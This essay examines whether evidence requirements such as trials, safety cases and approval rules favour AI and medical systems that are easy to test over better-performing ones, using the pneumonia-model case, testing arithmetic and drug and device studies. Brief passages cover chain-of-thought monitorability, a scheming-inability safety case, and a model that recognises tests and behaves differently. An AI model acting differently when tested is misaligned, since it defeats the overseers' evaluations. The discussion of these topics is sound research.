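# Do Evidence Requirements Decide Which AI Systems Reach Real-World Use?

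## What does it mean to require evidence before an AI system is used?

An evidence requirement is a rule or decision that a system may not be used until someone has presented specified evidence about it. Governments have long placed such requirements on aircraft and medicines. Regulators, buyers and developers now place them on artificial intelligence (AI), from hospital software to general-purpose language models. These requirements are meant to keep harmful or useless products away from people. They may also mean that a system that works well but has little evidence behind it goes unused, while a weaker system with more evidence is adopted.

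Researchers on a pneumonia project in the mid-1990s had to choose between two such systems for predicting which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the most accurate models were neural networks, whose predictions come from many numerical weights that nobody can easily read. The team instead chose logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up one weighted term for each fact about the patient, even though it reached an AUC of only 0.77 on one set of patient records, against 0.86 for a neural network. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

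Their reason came from another model, made of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that relied on the pattern might have sent asthmatics home. The researchers knew several ways to repair this error in the neural network, but they could not tell what other errors of the same kind it contained, perhaps about pregnant women. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma error too, but the team could find the weight on asthma in that model and change it.

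The cost of that caution is uncertain. On a second dataset, of 14,199 patients, the neural network led by only about 0.02.

### Performance, ease of testing and legibility

Performance means how well a system does its task in real use. A test score estimates performance, sometimes poorly. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, warns that companies often test a model on narrow tasks and then claim a broad ability such as reasoning. Performance also varies between tasks that look alike. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) cite a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution on one complex managerial task. Konrad and colleagues conclude that permission should cover a particular use of a model, never the model in general.

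A system is easy to test if it takes little time, money or data to establish how well it performs. It is legible if its builders made it so that an outsider can follow why it acts as it does. A system can have either property without the other, though people often treat them as the same. For example, no one may understand how a neural network finds mathematical proofs, but a proof-checking program can immediately verify whether each proof is valid. The logistic regression from the pneumonia project is legible but hard to test. Any doctor can read its weights, but finding out whether patients fare better when hospitals follow its advice would require a trial.

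A model can be readable without performing worse. Caruana and colleagues later built a model from separate curves and charts, each of which a doctor can inspect and redraw. On the larger pneumonia dataset, it reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a less readable method. An opaque system may also perform no better than a simple one. Konrad and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that some US courts consult on the risk of reoffending. In one study, it did no better than a model with two inputs.

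With language models, even the meaning of "legible" is unsettled. Many of these models write out a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) count a chain of thought as legible if a human can read and follow it, even if the reasoning is confused or wrong. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% of the maximum. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) instead gave weaker models part of the text and measured how often they could finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve models they compared but came eleventh on this measure. More accurate models tended to be less useful to weaker ones, but the correlation was modest (−0.39), and the model that ranked first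 for usefulness was third in accuracy. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report on legibility but define it differently. A regulator who required "legible reasoning" without defining it would therefore leave each company to choose its own test.

### Assurance and deployment

Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably, together with the evidence and argument behind that confidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) limits that confidence to operation within a defined scope. Two identical systems can therefore have very different assurance if their evidence or scope differs.

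Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, illustrate this with two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and report the same 94% accuracy. One hospital introduced the model through a randomised rollout, logged every case in which a clinician overrode it, and watched for drift. At the other, clinicians took it up as they liked and nobody kept a comparison group. Only the first hospital can defend its decision. Srivastava and Sah express the general rule as

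Conf(D | E) > τ(D),

where D is a decision such as "deploy this model", E is the available evidence, Conf is the confidence that the evidence warrants, and τ is the bar for that decision, which is higher where lives are at stake. They offer no single way to calculate Conf, so the formula is a way of organising the problem and gives no verdicts of its own. It does fit the pneumonia case. The neural network had the better test score, and the team's confidence in it still fell below the bar.

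Deployment means using a system outside testing, whether the users are the public, paying customers or staff at the company that built it. Some rules apply only when a company sells or releases a product, so they don't cover systems used only internally.

### Kinds of evidence

The simplest kind is conformity to a written rule. An assessor checks the product against a list of requirements, often before it goes on sale. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) calls this conformity assessment. New York City, for example, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a recent bias audit with a public summary. Formal verification is stricter, because engineers must prove mathematically that a system satisfies a specification. Both methods depend on the list or specification covering what matters. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced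 AI, opens with a drug company whose laboratory cleared a liquid medicine in 1937 after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. No one had tested whether it was poisonous, and it killed more than 100 people.

Statistical testing means running a system on many cases with known answers and counting the errors. It works on both opaque and readable systems, but the result holds only for cases that resemble the test cases. In the pneumonia example, the test patients came from the same records as the training patients, so mistakenly treating asthma as protective would have raised a model's test accuracy.

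A clinical trial can expose that kind of mistake. Researchers assign some patients to an intervention and others to go without it, then compare their outcomes. This separates the effect of the intervention from that of whatever else doctors were doing. A trial also requires patients, money and often years, and Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise care merely to collect cleaner data.

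When no single test can show that a system is safe, a developer may write a safety case. *Safe AI* (2022) includes a widely quoted definition of one as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The argument may combine proofs, test results and records of use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) cautions against combining evidence that shares a weakness, such as two sets of tests that rely on the same faulty simulator. A safety case ends in a yes-or-no claim, typically that deployment poses no unacceptable risk, and the reader still has to judge how much to believe it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats that judgment as a separate task and proposes expressing the belief as a probability.

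Monitoring after release draws evidence from a system's actual use. It cannot justify the first use, but a regulator can make continued use depend on it. In practice, such monitoring is limited. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which only 62 of 692 documents for AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contained a prospective study of the device after it reached the market. Developers have to plan for monitoring early. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a company that never recorded how often people used a system, or under what conditions, may be unable to work out its failure rate later.

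Researchers disagree about whether any of this evidence should include an explanation of how the system works. Konrad and colleagues say it should not be the deciding condition. Medical boards license surgeons based on examinations and supervised practice, without requiring a theory of the surgeon's cognition, and can withdraw the licence if results are bad. That argument is strongest where outsiders can check results and step in before much harm occurs. In the pneumonia project, the first sign of a hidden error could have been a death, and reading the model was an easy way to look for errors beforehand.

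### Who can demand it

Regulators have the most direct power to require evidence. Under approval regulation, the strictest form of evidence requirement, a firm may not legally market a product until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. *Certified Safe* gives the FDA's approval of drugs and the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types as the models. Legislators who consider extending this to general-purpose AI face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an evidence dilemma. Evidence of risk arrives slowly, so early rules may lock in measures that do not work, while delay may leave people unprotected. An approval rule resolves this dilemma by default, since it keeps the product off the market until the evidence arrives.

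Buyers can require evidence even when no law does. A hospital or government agency can refuse to sign a contract until the seller provides trial results. Many buyers, however, lack the means to judge what they receive. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "decision-maker's dilemma" for the situation of agency heads and compliance officers who must decide on a system without solid evidence of how it behaves in their own setting. Insurers can also require evidence by declining to cover an operator who cannot document a system's safety.

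Developers also set requirements for themselves. Google DeepMind's safety framework allows external deployment of a model only after the company has judged its assessment of certain dangerous capabilities acceptable. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research. This matters because a requirement can affect a release only if the company uses it in the decision.

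### Four responses to a requirement

Filtering is a form of steering that lets some finished systems into use and stops others. The pneumonia team filtered when it set the neural network aside and kept logistic regression.

Redesign happens earlier, when developers build a system differently so that they can prove it acceptable. For example, Caruana and colleagues built the later pneumonia model with editable curves because they wanted an accurate model that doctors could check and correct before use.

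Relabelling means changing what a system's maker claims it does, or who supervises it, so that less evidence is required, while the system itself stays much the same. For example, a company might sell a diagnostic program as advice for a doctor to review, because selling it as a replacement for the doctor's judgement would require more evidence.

Avoidance means using the system where the requirement does not apply, such as in another country. A developer that cannot get permission to sell a model might still use it internally. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal deployment among the main obstacles to approval rules for AI.

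Redesign may give the public a better system, but relabelling and avoidance can let a system go into use while the requirement meant to hold it back formally remains in place.

### What would count as steering

A requirement steers if it changes which systems people use, compared with what they would have used without it. Suppose nine in ten diagnostic programs on sale are easy to test. If hospitals would have bought the same programs without the requirement, it did not change the mix. Easily tested products may dominate because they cost less to build, are easier to repair, or work better. A rule that delays every product by a year also leaves the mix unchanged, although the delay may harm patients. Steering can be beneficial, since a toxicity test in 1937 would have steered patients away from a poison. To show that evidence requirements favour ease of testing or legibility over performance,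 a study has to establish both that the requirement changed what came into use and that the system left out would have performed better.

The pneumonia project largely provides the first of these for a single decision. The neural network was a strong candidate for a clinical trial, and the researchers recorded why they dropped it. No one knows whether it would have served patients better, because the trial that might have shown this never took place.

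It is less clear whether an evidence requirement kept Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO out of clinical use. The system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult published cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). When Microsoft announced its first results, King and Nori (2025) wrote in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the system was "not yet approved for clinical use" and needed evidence from real clinical settings. The cases were simulations, which leave open how well it would perform in everyday care. Microsoft also presented the system as a research demonstration that it intended to test further with health organisations, so it might have held the system back even without a regulator.

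Comparing the same technology under two sets of rules gives stronger evidence. If a company sells a learning system in one country and only a simpler version in another with stricter rules, the rules are a plausible cause, but companies also choose where to launch based on prices, competitors and the risk of lawsuits.

The other useful comparison is between the periods before and after a rule changed. US drug law offers two examples. A 1938 act required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug and gave the FDA 60 days to refuse it. Amendments in 1962 extended that period to 180 days and introduced clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety. But each change followed a drug disaster, which can make doctors and manufacturers more cautious even without a new law. Researchers can partly correct for this by checking whether the same products changed over the same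 years in a country that kept its old rules. Projects that companies never began are harder to count with either method because they seldom leave a record.

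## Why would a demand for proof favour systems that are easy to test?

The pneumonia researchers set aside their neural network because they could not rule out hidden errors in it. Ruling out rare errors takes a lot of work for any system, and the work grows with the number of situations the system has to handle. The same requirement can therefore create far more work for one developer than for another.

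### The zero-failure test

Suppose a regulator will approve a system only if it fails less often than once in a thousand trials. The simplest test is to run the system many times and approve it only if it never fails. If the true failure rate is p per trial, and one trial does not affect the next, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To have 95% confidence, the regulator chooses n so that a system failing at exactly the rate p would have only a 5% chance of passing:

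e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/p, or about 3/p.

A limit of one failure per thousand trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials, and a limit of one per million takes about 3 million.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, estimated how much driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so showing that driverless cars kill no more often would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet could complete the equivalent test for injuries in two months. A developer can therefore show fairly quickly that its cars rarely injure people, but would need far longer to show that they rarely kill people.

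Those figures are lower limits, because they assume a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a developer would need 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of showing that its fleet is safer than human drivers, if the fleet really causes 20% fewer deaths. If it causes only 5% fewer, the developer would need 215 billion. Although a large improvement is easier to demonstrate than a small one, a car's death rate gets harder to measure precisely as the car improves. An estimate within 20% of the true rate requires about 96 deaths, and a safer fleet has to drive further before that many occur.

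The arithmetic also assumes that roads, traffic and software stay the same throughout, and that the system behaves in the test as it will afterwards. The second assumption may not hold for a model that can recognise a test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one contributor agreed that conditions normally do change. They still found the calculation useful for exposing claims based on far too little driving, but preferred to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had.

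Prior confidence can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Imagine that a car fails either once per million trips or once per ten million, and nobody knows which. If engineers start by thinking the two equally likely, they need about 3.3 million trips without a failure to be 95% sure that they have the safer car. If they are already 90% sure, they need about 0.8 million. Inspecting a legible design might give them that initial confidence, provided that inspection reveals faults. The developers of an opaque system would need more test trips or some other evidence to compensate.

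### A narrow system and a broad one

Suppose a regulator limits driverless taxis to one serious failure per million trips. System A drives only on dry city streets in daylight and fails 0.5 times per million trips. System B drives in ten conditions, including snow, heavy rain and darkness, and fails 0.1 times per million trips in each. Both meet the standard, and B is five times as safe. The regulator applies the zero-failure test separately to each condition, because a clean record in sunshine is weak evidence of safety in snow.

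System A needs 3 million test trips. It would fail 1.5 times on average over that many trips, so its chance of passing is e^(−1.5), or about 22%. System B needs 3 million trips in each of ten conditions, or 30 million in all. It would fail 3 times on average, so its chance of passing is e^(−3), or about 5%. A is the worse system, yet it is more than four times as likely to pass, and its developer pays a tenth as much for the evidence.

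Now suppose the regulator allows one failure in each condition. The chance of at most one failure in n trips is e^(−pn) × (1 + pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 4.74. Each condition therefore needs about 4.74 million trips. A would fail 2.37 times on average and pass about 31% of the time. B would fail 0.47 times on average in each condition, so it would pass any one condition about 92% of the time and all ten about 42% of the time.

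| System | True failures per 10 million trips | Test trips, no failures allowed | Chance of passing | Test trips, one failure allowed per condition | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (one condition) | 5 | 3 million | 22% | 4.74 million | 31% |
| B (ten conditions) | 1 | 30 million | 5% | 47.4 million | 42% |

In any single condition, a system that fails exactly once per million trips has a 5% chance of passing each test, so the two tests are equally strict towards it. But the zero-failure test favours A and the one-failure test favours B. A zero-failure rule is harsh on a system that needs a lot of testing, because one unlucky failure at any point ends the attempt.

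The regulator could instead spread 3 million trips across all ten conditions and count the failures together. B would then pass about 74% of the time. But a pooled test can hide a weakness. A system that failed five times per million trips in snow, five times the limit, and never failed in the other nine conditions would average half a failure per million trips. It would therefore pass as often as A.

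### What the developer would build

A developer who understands the test can work all this out before building anything. In a simple model, it chooses the design with the highest value of

P(pass) × value of approval − cost of evidence.

Suppose a million test trips cost $1 million and approval of A is worth $100 million. Under the zero-failure test, A has an expected return of 0.22 × 100 − 3, or about $19 million. Suppose B is worth three times as much because it can work in all weathers. Its expected return is 0.05 × 300 − 30, a loss of about $15 million. Even if testing were free, B's expected return would be lower than A's, since 5% of $300 million is less than 22% of $100 million. At this price for testing, B would have to be worth nearly ten times as much as A to match A's expected return.

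In practice the developer would stop testing at the first failure. That cuts B's average testing bill from $30 million to $9.5 million and turns its expected loss into an expected gain of about $5 million. A's expected return also rises, to nearly $21 million, so the developer still builds A.

Under the one-failure test, the developer would choose B instead. Even if the developer pays for every trip, B returns about $79 million on average and A about $27 million. But this depends on approval of B being worth more than approval of A. If both were worth $100 million, the developer would expect to lose about $5 million on B, even though B is safer and more likely to pass.

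In this example the requirement works through redesign: the regulator never rejects B, because the developer never builds it.

The developer might also build B and seek approval only for dry streets in daylight. B would pass that single test about 74% of the time, giving an expected return of about $71 million before any extra cost of building it. So if the regulator grants permission for one condition at a time, as Konrad and colleagues recommend for AI models, the requirement may favour limiting where a good system is used over building a narrow one. The developer could add conditions as B passed further tests.

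Applying for ten permissions separately also gives a bad system ten chances to pass by luck, and statisticians often correct for this by making each test stricter. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus conclude that this correction is appropriate when research costs the same however many claims the applicant tests, but unnecessary when costs rise in proportion to the number of claims. B fits the proportional case, since each condition needs its own 3 million trips.

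### Effort follows measurement

The taxi example treats each design's failure rate as fixed, but developers decide how much work to put into each aspect of a system. Economists have studied how measurement affects such decisions. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them well. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task to maximise pay minus the cost of effort. If that cost depends on the total amount of work, higher pay for one task draws effort away from the others. Their best-known example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, a factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of lower quality.

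Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should reward a measurable task less strongly when it competes with tasks that are hard to measure. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even when part of the job can be measured well. A regulator is less able to weaken the reward, because approval often determines whether a product can be sold at all. If a test covers common errors but not rare ones, developers have a strong reason to work on the common ones. But this distortion depends on the two kinds of work competing for the same time and money. Some work, such as improving a car's sensors, may reduce both common and rare errors.

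*Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) applies this reasoning to a setting closer to product approval. In its model, a government agency proposes a regulation to an overseer who can see only some of the agency's work and can only veto the proposal. The agency puts too much effort into what the overseer can observe and too little into the rest, but oversight can still raise the overall quality of regulation. An approval test for AI might likewise distort developers' effort and still leave the public with better systems than no test would.

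### Who applies, and when they give up

A regulator sees only the products that companies submit. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, analyse a game in which a company knows more about its product than the regulator does. In each period the company can submit the product, pay for another public experiment, or withdraw. Companies with the most favourable private information and early results tend to submit first, while the others keep experimenting or withdraw. The regulator can deter the worst products this way, but it cannot screen out those just below its standard, and the products it approves are often only just good enough.

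The cost of experiments affects which mistakes the regulator makes. In the model, when companies have done little testing, wrongly rejected good products come mostly from small companies, for which experiments cost more, and wrongly approved bad ones come mostly from large companies. After a long period of testing, the pattern reverses, because a small company that has paid for many costly experiments looks serious and the regulator is more inclined to trust it. Carpenter and Ting found support for this reversal in FDA approvals of new drugs, although the data are observational. A company's size and money can therefore influence approval separately from the product's quality.

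*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) examines when an applicant stops gathering evidence. The company and the regulator begin with the same estimate of the chance that a product is good, and each result moves the estimate up or down. The company pays for research until the estimate either reaches the level needed for approval or falls so low that further research is not worth the cost. If the approval standard is higher, the company gives up at a higher estimate, because it must pay for more research to earn the same reward.

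A regulator has a reason to set the standard too high, because it benefits from extra evidence and does not pay for it. If it can keep asking for more evidence, companies expect it to and abandon products sooner. Henry and Ottaviani show that the regulator does better by committing in advance to a more lenient standard than it would otherwise apply, because companies then continue research they would have dropped. When research is costly, companies abandon too many good products under every arrangement the economists compare.

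That suggests a system like B faces another obstacle besides its low chance of passing. Its developer may cancel the whole programme after one early failure in snow, even if the failure was bad luck. The record of drug and device regulation can be used to check whether real companies cut research when approval becomes more demanding.

### Tests that keep weak products away

Other models, in which the applicant already knows whether its product works, give more reason to expect strict requirements to select for quality. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) shows that a regulator can then keep undesirable products away by making the test hard enough that applying for them loses money. If a trial costs c and approval is worth b, a company applies only when its chance of approval exceeds c/b. The regulator should therefore set the test so that a worthless product passes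 with a probability no higher than c/b. Companies with good products still find it profitable to apply.

Tetenov estimated that late-stage trials for a representative drug cost $119.2 million and that approval is worth $802 million. The ratio of cost to value is 14.9%, well above the conventional 5% limit on the chance of approving an ineffective product. In *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), a lecture on the same model, Tetenov adds that drugs in the top tenth by sales earn 5.5 times the average, which lowers their ratio to 2.7%. The limit needed to deter bluffing therefore depends on the cost of trials and the value of approval, so a single percentage will not suit every product.

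*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million by applying, so it doesn't apply, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. If there were 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective. Tightening the test so that only 0.5% of ineffective drugs are approved makes it unprofitable again to apply with one.

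They also compare simplified versions of the FDA's own procedures, assuming trials that cost $50 million. A company with a placebo worth $10 billion if approved would expect to lose $44 million if it needed two successful trials, but to gain $444 million if it ran two and needed only one to succeed. These cases give the regulator a reason to be strict that is unrelated to ease of testing, since a weak test encourages companies to submit products that don't work. A weak test may also encourage manipulation. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) makes the related point that a suitable threshold discourages companies from seeking a lucky result, as long as collecting data is expensive.

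Tetenov's rule gives a different result when the cost of proof varies between designs. Suppose the taxi developer has to pay for the whole zero-failure test in advance, at $1 million per million trips. Applying for A is worthwhile once approval is worth more than about $13 million. A dangerous one-condition system that fails twice per million trips would pass only 0.25% of the time, so its developer would apply only if approval were worth more than about $1.2 billion. The test is meant to deter such systems, but it also deters the developer of B, the broad system and the safest of the three, unless approval is worth more than about $600 million.

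The rule suggests that the regulator can relax the statistical standard where proof costs more, because the expense already discourages bluffing. B's $30 million test for an approval worth $300 million gives a ratio of 10%, while A's $3 million test for an approval worth $100 million gives 3%. If the purpose is deterrence, a 5% significance level is therefore too strict for B and too lenient for A.

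The theory is less settled when applicants choose what kind of evidence to produce. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), an earlier draft by Tetenov, considers applicants who know their product's quality exactly and can spend as much as they like on testing. The regulator could then ignore the results and approve any applicant who spent as much on testing as a worthless product would earn if approved. Only companies with good products would spend that much, so the spending alone would identify them. Tetenov's 2017 lecture leaves open whether a regulator should discourage some trial designs to steer applicants towards others.

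Deterrence also works only on people who know, or strongly suspect, that their product is bad. The pneumonia team would have applied in good faith with a model that treated asthma as protective. Tetenov extends the result to uncertain applicants, but only if the applicant's gain from approval levels off as the product gets better. In a counterexample, a product has a 90% chance of being harmful and a 10% chance of being good, and a good one earns ten times as much as one with no effect. The company profits on average from testing it, while the regulator expects a loss. Real companies' motives may be more complicated than these models allow, as *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) cautions about its own account of the FDA.

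Most of these models end in a single decision. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, study rewards that arrive in stages as evidence builds up. They score the evidence so that a worthless product has at most a 1/a chance of reaching a score of a. A reward of r at that score therefore earns the applicant at most r/a on average from a worthless product. If these amounts total no more than the applicant's entry cost, a worthless product does not make a profit on average, whenever the applicant chooses to stop. With a $50 million entry cost, for example, the regulator could allow $500 million of sales profit at a score of 20 and a further $5 billion at 200. A developer could use early income to pay for later evidence, which might help broad systems that are expensive to prove.

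### When theory predicts no steering

Easily tested systems lose most of their advantage when testing is cheap. If test trips cost almost nothing, the regulator could demand about 29 million in each condition and allow 20 failures. A and B would both pass more than 90% of the time, and buyers would choose between them. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a regulator that commits to a standard can approve every good product and no bad ones if research is free and instant. Someone other than the applicant could also pay for testing. Chugg and colleagues describe a related model in which the regulator subsidises part of the applicant's experiments. Cheap trials help only if they resemble real use, so a fast but inaccurate simulator would not solve the problem.

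A requirement is also unlikely to favour easily tested systems if every design costs the same to prove. When A and B are each tested on 3 million trips in total, A passes 22% of the time and B 74%, so the requirement favours B, the better system. A fixed application fee would not favour the easily tested design either, though it might stop developers from building products with small markets.

The prediction also fails if developers can easily avoid the requirement. Suppose the taxi developer could sell B as an aid to a human driver, with no new evidence, and make $25 million. That is more than the $19 million it expects from putting A through the zero-failure test, so it would build B instead. It might also choose B if it could use it in a country without the requirement.

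## Have approval rules been shown to change what companies develop?

In the taxi example, the developer never built the safer system because proving it safe would have cost too much. To find out whether this happens in real industries, researchers have to look for products that were never developed. Economists have tried this with drugs and medical devices by comparing products that faced different demands for evidence. They have found good evidence that long or expensive testing discourages development. It is less clear whether patients would be better off with less testing.

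### Treatments that take longer to test

Cancer is a good place to look for missing products because doctors group patients by the organ affected and how far the disease has spread. Each group is a possible market for a drug, whether or not anyone has developed one. A company usually has to show that a cancer drug lengthens survival, which takes longer when patients live longer. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) describes two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. The trial in patients whose cancer had spread took 3 years and was funded by a private company, while the trial in patients with localised cancer took 18 years and was funded by the US National Cancer Institute.

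Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Combinations with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 8.7% fewer trials. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant organs, where about 10% of patients survived five years, and about 6,000 for localised cancers, where about 70% did. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

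This pattern could have other causes. Early cancers might be harder to treat, or demand for new drugs against them might be lower. Blood cancers help to separate these explanations. For leukaemia and lymphoma drugs, the FDA accepts blood cell counts and related bone marrow measurements as surrogate endpoints, which are early measures that stand in for the outcome patients care about. Companies therefore don't have to wait to see how long patients live. In a sample of approved drugs, 92% of approvals for blood cancers relied on a surrogate endpoint, compared with 53% for other cancers.

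Among blood cancers, higher survival was not associated with fewer trials. Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. But Budish and colleagues found no significant difference in groups where patients die quickly, for whom even a survival trial is short. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have had more trials in those groups too. Blood cancers could still differ from other cancers in some way that matters only for patients who live longer.

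A shift towards quicker projects may be reasonable, since the public also benefits from getting a treatment sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public and private funders. A 10-point rise in survival was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones, so companies avoided long trials more than public funders did. The registry did not record a funder for about half the trials.

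If survival from other cancers had followed the pattern of blood cancers between 1973 and 2003, five-year survival would have been an estimated 13.2 percentage points higher on average, adding about 1.07 years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, the shortfall came to about 890,000 lost life-years (95% confidence interval roughly 70,000 to 1.7 million). This figure also includes the ordinary benefit of finishing research sooner, so it does not measure how far companies' choices departed from the public interest.

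The estimate also assumes that other cancers could have early measures as reliable as those for blood cancers, which may not be possible. PSA, for example, is a protein whose blood level tends to be higher when prostate cancer is more extensive, but a drug could lower PSA without helping anyone live longer. In that case, an easier test would attract more research without producing better treatments.

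### Trial length and patent life

A long trial delays a company's income and also uses up time on its patent. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file when they discover a drug. If a company filed on the day its trial began, a 3-year trial would leave 17 years of protection, while an 18-year trial would leave 2. US law can restore half a year for each year of trials, up to 5 years, so the drug with the 18-year trial might get 7 years in total.

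Budish and colleagues estimate that each extra year before a drug reaches the market reduces research by 7% to 23%, but they could not tell how much of the reduction was due to lost patent time and how much to companies' impatience for profits. Starting every patent when the drug goes on sale would solve only the patent problem, because the company would still wait 18 years for its first sale. A valid surrogate endpoint would shorten the wait and preserve more of the patent.

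Medical devices in the European Union (EU) have no equivalent extension. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) describes an economic model in which three more years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development aimed at the EU by about 13%. This prediction is based on assumed incentives, and nobody has yet observed such a change.

### Products with no agreed test

Companies can also face delays because nobody has settled what evidence is enough. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied 847 high-risk medical devices using FDA approval records from 1977 to 2007. The first device of a new type took 7.2 months (34%) longer to win approval than the next one submitted after that approval. For drugs, later products waited slightly longer. Drug trials usually follow a standard sequence, whereas a device maker may not know in advance what kind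 of study the FDA will accept.

The first device of a type might also take longer because its technology is unfamiliar. Stern could separate the two explanations because the FDA sometimes gives a familiar technology a new product code after a design change. For example, some later implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, received a new code because they used two electrodes in the heart instead of one. Among 183 heart devices, approval took 5 to 7 months longer for the first device in a new code, even after Stern accounted for whether the technology was new.

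New technology added no detectable delay of its own. However, the heart devices fell into only eight groups of related technology, and the estimate of that delay has a margin of error of about 11 months in either direction. Novelty could therefore still cause a substantial delay.

Stern also examined what happened when the FDA published guidance on how it would evaluate four groups of heart devices. One group was drug-coated stents, small tubes that hold open narrowed arteries and release medicine to keep them from narrowing again. Companies had already submitted five of these stents for approval when the guidance for them appeared in 2008. After matching applications with similar ones for devices that had no guidance, Stern estimated that guidance cut approval times by 6.1 months, or 41%. Only 15 applications came after the guidance, and the FDA chose which devices to write it for. Reviewers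 might have become faster with those devices as they gained experience, even without guidance.

These results measure delays to devices that were eventually approved, so they do not show how many devices companies abandoned. Stern did find that small, privately held companies made up a smaller share of the first entrants to a market than of later entrants (7% to 17% versus 14% to 23%, depending on the definition). The differences were statistically weak, but they fit the idea that companies with little money wait for another company to establish what the FDA will accept.

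### What stricter testing buys

Testing also helps doctors tell good products from bad ones. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compared the markets for coronary stents in the EU and the United States. The FDA required evidence that a stent was safe and effective, while the EU's standard covered only safety. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, a summary from the health economics institute Penn LDI, reports that about 85% of stents on the US market had been through a published clinical trial, compared with 20% in the EU. Europeans had more stents to choose from (109 over the course of the study) and got them earlier.

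Grennan and Town used monthly records of how many stents hospitals bought and at what prices, and found patterns consistent with doctors learning useful information from the stricter US testing. They built a model to weigh this information against the delay, the cost of trials and the smaller choice of products. In the model, US policy was indistinguishable from the policy that gave the greatest total benefit to buyers and sellers, while the EU would have gained from requiring more testing. In a summary published by the London School of Economics, they estimated that the best trial length was at least 16 to 17 months longer than the EU's old rules required.

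So the US requirement kept some stents off the market, or delayed them, and buyers may still have been better off. That result depends on the value assigned to information and choice in the model, and Grennan and Town warn against assuming that it applies to other products. Their comparison also includes only stents that reached at least one of the two markets. A company that expected to sell a stent in Europe could develop it even if US approval looked too expensive, so differences between the markets may reflect companies' decisions not to seek US approval as well as regulators' decisions to reject or delay stents.

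### When the FDA asks for less

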